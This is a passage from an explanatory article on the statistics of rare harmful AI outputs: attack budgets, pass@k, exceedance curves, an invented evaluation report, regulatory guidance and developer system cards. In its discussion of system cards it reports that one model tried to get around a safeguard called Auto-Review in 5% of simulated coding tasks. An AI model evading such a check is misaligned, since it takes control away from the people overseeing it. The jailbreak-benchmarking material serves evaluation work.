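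### Success within a budget and effort to first success

For adaptive attackers, a tester can report the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within a stated budget. The budget should include the number of attempts, the time or money, and the attacker's skill, tools and access to the model. Reporting this share at several budgets gives a curve, which a reader can compare with the resources available to a particular kind of attacker.

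Comparisons are fair only if the budgets match. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack methods on the same 50 requests. One method led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses per request and the other only one. When both could draw at most five, it trailed by 50 points. The first method also ran fewer separate searches after the change, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Even when methods draw the same number of responses, some need far more computing power to prepare each attempt.

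Larger sampling budgets also magnify grading errors, because each extra response is another chance for a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses per request from Llama 2, an older open model. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted an attack as successful on every request, while a model grader with detailed instructions did so on half. False negatives lower pass^k. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good runs, even a perfect system has a measured pass^8 of 85%.

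The other option is to report the number of attempts to first success. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, the average is 1/p. But if attempts never succeed in some scenarios, the overall average is infinite, and averaging only the scenarios with a success makes the system look weaker than it is. The median avoids both problems. In the coding test of Opus 5, attackers succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, so the median was more than 200 attempts.

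Effort can also be measured in money. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost of finding one attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the test, puts the cost for these models above $14,200.

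If the unsuccessful search cost $14,200, that claim is a little too strong, because the search may just have been unlucky. If successes arrive at a constant average rate per dollar, the rule of three gives a 95% lower limit on the average cost per success of a third of the amount spent, or about $4,700. That is still about 80 times the cost for Grok 4.5. The limit applies only to this set of attacks, and a better method might be cheaper.

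A legitimate user can also calculate a cost per success by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* stresses that the total must include failed attempts, error recovery and human review time. An agent that costs $1 per run and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success if a program can check the result. If a person spends $20 worth of time checking each run, the cost per success is $42.

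### Whether pass@k flatters

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects that pass@k makes almost anything look good. A roll of a 20-sided die "succeeds" 5% of the time, but its pass@100 is 99.4%. He calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" and says that people who use agents are far less forgiving, and will conclude that a product is junk if they have to try ten times for one good result. He considers pass^k much better for the many jobs that consist of several steps that must all succeed.

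*Don't Pass@k* adds the statistical objection that pass@k ranks models unstably when there are few runs per task, especially when k is close to the number of runs, n. If k equals n, a task scores 1 if any run succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky run can decide the score. The paper recommends estimating each model's average success probability and reporting an interval around it. This estimate ranks models in the same order as average accuracy.

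Both objections are good reasons not to advertise an assistant with pass@k, but they have much less force for misuse, where a high pass@k is bad news for the developer. An attacker discards failed attempts, so a measure that ignores them describes the attacker's position correctly. An average success rate can't replace pass@k, because models with equal averages can differ greatly after many attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

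Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the successful run. Brooker accepts the measure when tasks are simple, checks are reliable and no person has to be involved. An attacker on a computer network often has a reliable check, since a stolen password either works or doesn't. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may need weeks to find out which, if any, work. In that case pass@10 overstates what the novice can achieve, and a more realistic k is the number of protocols the novice has time to test.

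## Writing the report and checking one

A report on rare outcomes should lead with a figure its readers can act on. For example, an operator whose staff can handle 400 serious conversations a day needs the daily exceedance frequency at the severity where its rules call for a person to step in. Because those rules set the threshold, the analyst can't choose one that makes the results look better.

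Other reports have readers with different thresholds. A school may care about every outcome at level 4 or above, and a hospital only about those at level 8. The analyst should then publish the whole exceedance curve, with the rates on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis 10 centimetres high that runs from 0 to 100 per 100,000, a rate of 2 would be 2 millimetres above the bottom and a rate of 0.2 would look like zero. On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold drop takes up the same height. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so where a test found no events, the analyst should plot the upper confidence limit and label it as a limit. The severity axis should be logarithmic only if severity is measured as a quantity, such as money.

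A tail mean suits decisions that depend on how bad the failures are. Suppose two refund agents each overpay on 1% of refunds, one by an average of $20 and the other by $2,000. Their overpayment rates are the same, but the tail mean of the worst 1% shows how much money the company should set aside for each. A tail mean requires a scale on which the distances between values are meaningful.

Many severity scales are only ordinal. On these scales, a quantile is safer than a tail mean because it depends only on the order of the levels. "99.9% of conversations score 4 or lower" stays true if someone renumbers the levels, including the 4, without changing their order. Exceedance probabilities have the same advantage, so quantiles are mainly useful to readers who start from a share of runs, such as an auditor who wants to know how severe the one-in-a-thousand conversation is. A quantile doesn't show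 how scores are distributed above it, so the report should give the rate at the top level next to it.

### When two curves cross

If one system's exceedance curve is never above the other's, and is below it at some thresholds, everyone who prefers milder outcomes should choose that system. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Neither A nor B from the first section dominates the other, because B has the lower rate at threshold 4 and A has the lower rate at threshold 7.

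Second-order stochastic dominance can settle some of these cases. One system dominates another if its tail mean is no higher for any fraction of worst runs, and lower for some. A's tail mean is 4 for every fraction up to 5%, while B's falls from 10 for the worst 1% to 4 for the worst 5%. Beyond that the two are equal, so A dominates B. Anyone for whom each extra point of severity matters at least as much as the point before should consider A at least as good as B. A reader who considers a 4 and a 10 equally unacceptable doesn't weigh severity this way, and can reasonably choose B.

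This conclusion depends on the numbers attached to the levels. If the scale's designers had given level 4 the value 9, A would still have the lower tail mean for the worst 1% of runs (9 against 10), but B would have the lower one for the worst 5% (4 against 9), so neither would dominate. First-order dominance, however, holds under any renumbering that keeps the levels in the same order.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used both kinds of dominance to rank language models. Strict dominance rarely holds between real test results, so they measure how far a pair of systems departs from it. For first-order dominance, they take the difference between the two systems' quantiles at every level and square it. The violation ratio is the part of the total that contradicts the claim of dominance. To test the claim that A dominates B, note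 that B is worse by 6 points in the worst 1% of runs, while A is worse by 1 point in the next 2% and by 2 points in the 2% after that. The ratio is

(0.02 × 1² + 0.02 × 2²) / (0.01 × 6² + 0.02 × 1² + 0.02 × 2²) = 0.10 / 0.46 ≈ 0.22.

A ratio of 0 means A dominates, and a ratio of 1 means B does. With two systems, a ratio below one half puts A ahead. With more, Nitsure and colleagues average each system's ratios against all the others and rank the systems by that average. They also test the differences between systems for statistical significance, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of pairs. The second-order version replaces the quantiles with their running totals, starting from the worst outcomes.

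Their main example compares 12 models on 5,000 instructions, with eight automatic quality scores for each answer. Flan-T5 came close to last in both the first-order and the second-order ranking, but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others. Nitsure and colleagues explain that a win rate measures how often a model wins but not how badly it loses. The same thing happens with A and B. If one draws a random run of each, B has the milder outcome 4.95% of the time and A 4.80%, and the rest are ties. B therefore wins slightly more often, even though ten of its runs are at the top of the scale.

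The method always produces an order, even when the curves cross, but that order can depend on the scale. If B's ten worst runs had scored 5 instead of 10, the violation ratio would be 0.10/0.11, or 0.91, and B would rank ahead. Nitsure and colleagues combine their eight scores by first converting each to its percentile among all the models' answers. This makes the scores comparable but discards the distances between answers on each score. An answer ten times worse than the next worst ends up only slightly below it. The resulting tail means therefore measure how low a model's answers rank among those of the models compared, not how severe the harm is.

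Their second experiment shows that the choice of inputs and the grading method can change how models rank. Five open models completed toxic and non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, in roughly equal numbers. MPT-30B did best on the toxic openings and on the combined set, but Llama 2 7B did best on the non-toxic ones. When the grader scored each opening together with its completion, Falcon 40B moved from fourth place to second. Ordinary users presumably send far fewer toxic openings than non-toxic ones, so the combined ranking may not hold for them.

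### A complete entry

The following entry is invented. A company wants to release a new version of its chatbot and has replayed 200,000 logged conversations with it. The severity scale runs from 0 to 10. A user who followed the advice would probably need medical treatment at level 7 and would probably die at level 9. The company chose 7 as its main threshold because its rules require a person to intervene at that level.

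| Threshold | Conversations at or above it | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval | Expected per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 210 | 105 | 91 to 120 | 5,250 (4,600 to 6,000) |
| 6 | 50 | 25 | 19 to 33 | 1,250 (930 to 1,650) |
| **7** | **14** | **7** | **3.8 to 11.7** | **350 (190 to 590)** |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 to 5.1 | 100 (27 to 260) |
| 9 | 0 | none seen | below 1.5 | below 75 |

The table gives a separate Clopper-Pearson interval for each threshold, except in the last row, which gives a one-sided limit from the rule of three. The daily figures assume 5 million conversations a day. Readers who prefer quantiles can also get them from the table. For example, the 99.9% quantile is 5.

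The table would mean little without the conditions of the test.

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input source | A random sample of September's logs. The new version answers each logged user message in turn, and a conversation counts at the severity of its worst reply. |
| Exclusions | Business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who opted out. The 5 million a day excludes them too. |
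| Known mismatches | Users' later messages respond to the old version's replies. Signs of distress and a question about medicine doses occur together in 0.03% of the sample but in 0.05% of this week's traffic. |
| System and sampling | The release candidate, with the live system prompt and the live sampling settings; one run per conversation. |
| Safeguards | All filters on, as in live use. |
| Grading | A model scored every conversation. Two clinicians then rescored all 640 that it had placed at 5 or above. In a separate set of 120 known events at level 7 or above, the model had placed 108 (90%) at 5 or above. |

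The results of a synthetic stress test go in a separate box:

| Stress suite | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result at threshold 7 | 50 of 1,000 runs, or 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%) |
| Inputs | 1,000 prompts by a language model, one run each. A quarter combine distress with a question about doses. |
| Use of the figure | A conditional rate for these prompts. It is not an estimate of how often the event occurs in live use. |

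Multiplying the 5.0% by 5 million conversations would give 250,000 events a day, about 700 times the replay estimate. The two results are consistent. Suppose all 50 failures occurred on the 250 prompts with both properties, a failure rate of 20%. The replay sample contained 60 such conversations (0.03%), which at that rate would produce 12 events. If the company finds that 12 of its 14 events did come from those conversations, the suite has identified the cause of most of the risk.

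That also lets readers judge the mismatch. If the combination now occurs in 0.05% of conversations, the extra 0.02% would raise the estimate from 7 to about 11 events per 100,000 at the same failure rate. Such a change in traffic can matter nearly as much as the sampling error, but the confidence interval doesn't account for it.

The clinicians' review matters even more. If the grader had placed 96 conversations at level 7 or above, the company would have reported 48 per 100,000 without the review, nearly seven times the confirmed rate. Missed events make the reported rate too low. If the clinicians never see a tenth of the real events, the corrected estimate at threshold 7 rises to 7.8 per 100,000 and the limit at threshold 9 rises to 1.7. The correction at threshold 9 assumes that the grader recognises the worst cases as reliably as those at level 7.

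The range from 190 to 590 is for the average number of events per day. Even if that average were exactly 350 and the events were independent, the count on a single day could easily fall anywhere from 313 to 387. A manager planning staffing needs to allow for both kinds of variation, and for days when a news story prompts many people to ask the chatbot the same dangerous question.

### Official guidance

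Current guidance covers some of these items. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has sections on defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, but NIST expects better reports to help people who buy those systems too.

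Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as accepting that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which the draft treats as an emerging practice. The comment builds on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues and asks NIST to go further. It recommends that reports include worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity, because a mean and its standard error can hide both. It also asks for each task's results across repeated runs, and for a warning against treating a single run as evidence of reliable capability.

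These recommendations would make the difference between A and B visible, but they don't fully cover rare events. A worst case is hard to interpret without the number of runs. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, which is enough to reveal large inconsistencies but has only a 5% chance of showing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. A distribution of severity also describes only the benchmark's own tasks unless someone connects those tasks to real use.

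The researchers also endorse releasing transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. In their own work, they used a model to search the transcripts of customer-service agents for broken rules. The most common violation it flagged across all models was incorrect charges and refunds, which final accuracy scores would not have revealed. For an entry like the one above, an outsider could use the 14 transcripts at level 7 or above to check both the grading and the severity scale, once the company had removed personal details.

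In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. It recommends that test conditions be as close to real use as practicable and that evaluators compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can score easily instead of what they want to know. This is a danger for severity scales, because a program can detect a forbidden word much more easily than it can judge whether advice would injure someone.

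However, NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results, red-team tests and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the rates in the invented entry are propensities, so an evaluator would need other advice on how to report them. A representative sample is also not enough to check a grader of rare events, because it will usually contain none of those events.

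### Duties under the EU Code

Developers of the most advanced AI models who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. This commitment is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and its drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

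The company can largely choose the form of the estimate. The examples include a qualitative score such as "moderate", a qualitative matrix ("unlikely" probability and "high" impact), and a numerical matrix with a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. Several cells of the numerical matrix would form a coarse exceedance curve. But the numerical example doesn't specify a period or a number of uses, and a probability of 1% to 2% means little unless the reader knows whether it applies to a year, a user or the model's whole time on the market.

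Signatories also set risk tiers, which must be measurable, and decide whether the risk is acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and they can base it on the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer that has compared its forecasts with live traffic can therefore use the results directly to choose the margin, while others will have to guess it.

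The company explains all this in a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. The report contains the results of every relevant evaluation, how the company scored them, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five transcripts can show what an ordinary run looks like, but a failure that occurs in 7 of every 100,000 runs has about 1 chance in 3,000 of appearing among them. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk and by allowing the AI Office to request a larger random sample.

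The Code's standard of rigour covers internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Companies can show internal validity through, for example, large enough samples, tests of statistical significance and agreement between human graders. For external validity, they can document how the test environment differs from the real world, and the known mismatches in the invented entry would belong in that documentation. The Code does not require any particular interval or threshold, so one company could meet the duty with a full curve and another with the word "moderate". The public may not see the difference, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk.

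CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that these steps feed into one another, so evaluations and post-release monitoring both inform the estimate of probability and severity. A test of the model's outputs covers only part of the path from output to injury. A dangerous answer leads to injury only if someone acts on it, and the company needs other evidence for that step.

### What developers publish

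System cards from 2026 differ in how much a reader can reconstruct. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives a clear denominator, the turn, for its forecasts from replayed traffic, and a rule for calling a change significant. But it classifies each reply only as violating the policy or not, so a reader can't calculate the rate of the worst violations from the overall figure.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attack tests in enough detail for readers to compute confidence intervals. Attacks succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios (95% interval 19% to 49%) and in 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios (0.2% to 34%). If the scenarios are a fair sample of such attacks, the difference between the two success rates could still be due to chance. The tests also record only whether an attack succeeded, so they do not distinguish one that leaks a file name from one that empties a bank account.

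In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. A report of this ratio needs to include the counts behind it. If Sol had 20 flags and Astra 10, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.23 to 1.07, so Astra might be no better. With 200 and 100 flags, it would run from 0.39 to 0.64. The ratio also doesn't show whether the serious events occurred in 1 task in 100 or 1 in 5,000.

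Figures lose more context as others repeat them. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's commentary for business customers, reports that Astra never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review, while Sol tried to 5% of the time. A customer would need to know what the 5% is a share of. If the denominator is all 54,000 tasks in the simulation, Astra's zero attempts rule out rates above about 6 per 100,000. If it is 100 tasks in which the safeguard had blocked something, they rule out only rates above 3%.

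OpenAI's safety overview describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", based on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. This comparison can help a customer choose between Astra and Sol for similar requests, but because the requests were selected, the customer can't use it to estimate how many unsafe answers to expect from either.

### Whether small numbers give false confidence

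A rate like 7 per 100,000 can make a test look more exact than it is. Readers may assume the interval of 3.8 to 11.7 covers all the uncertainty, when it covers only the uncertainty from sampling conversations. A manager may repeat the 7 without mentioning the exclusions and safeguards, and the next reader may mistake it for a property of the system.

This objection is partly right, and past forecasts show how large the problem is. When OpenAI compared its forecasts with live traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If errors of that size follow a log-normal distribution and are added to the sampling error, the interval in the invented entry widens to about 1.9 to 26 per 100,000, or 95 to 1,300 events a day. This may be slightly too wide, because the factor of 1.5 already includes some sampling error. But OpenAI's worst forecast was off by a factor of 21, far more than would be expected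 under that distribution. A company with its own record of forecasts should print the wider interval beside the narrow one and label both.

Evaluators who leave out the uncertainty usually report only that the system passed, but that result is no more certain than one reported with its uncertainty. At 95% confidence, 1,000 clean runs are still consistent with an event rate of up to 0.3%, or 15,000 events a day at 5 million conversations a day. The pass also depends on the source of the inputs, the grader and the safeguards, but the reader can't tell how. NIST says that accurate claims about AI systems require open communication of uncertainty, and notes that some benchmark results still appear without error bars.

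Monitoring can also show that a bound with stated conditions was wrong, which it can't do for a result reported only as "passed". If the company predicts fewer than 75 events a day at level 9 and its monitoring confirms 200, it knows that some assumption failed and can look for it.

The objection is stronger for a new product without logs, or for attacks that no one has invented yet. A daily count would then be a guess, even if it looked precise, so the developer should report only conditional rates and describe in words what is unknown about real use.

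In the other cases, putting the main conditions in the same sentence as the number reduces the danger, because people copy sentences without their footnotes. A report could say, "In replayed September conversations with all filters on, about 7 in 100,000 reached level 7, and the true rate could plausibly be several times higher or lower." Rounding also helps, since 14 events are too few to justify writing the rate as 7.00 per 100,000 instead of 7.

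### Questions for judging a report

1. What counts as an event, and did the authors fix the threshold before they saw the scores?
2. What do they count the events against, and over what period?
3. Where did the inputs come from, and which parts of real use do they leave out?
4. How often do the risky properties occur together in the test, and how often in real use?
5. How many events lie behind the rate? If there were none, how many runs were there, and what rate do they exclude?
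6. Does the interval allow for repeated or related prompts?
7. Who checked the grader, and is its false-positive rate well below the rate in the report?
8. Did the test use the same model version, sampling settings and safeguards as real users get?
9. How many attempts does the figure allow, and could an attacker make more?
10. Do the authors use a conditional rate as if it were a forecast for real use?
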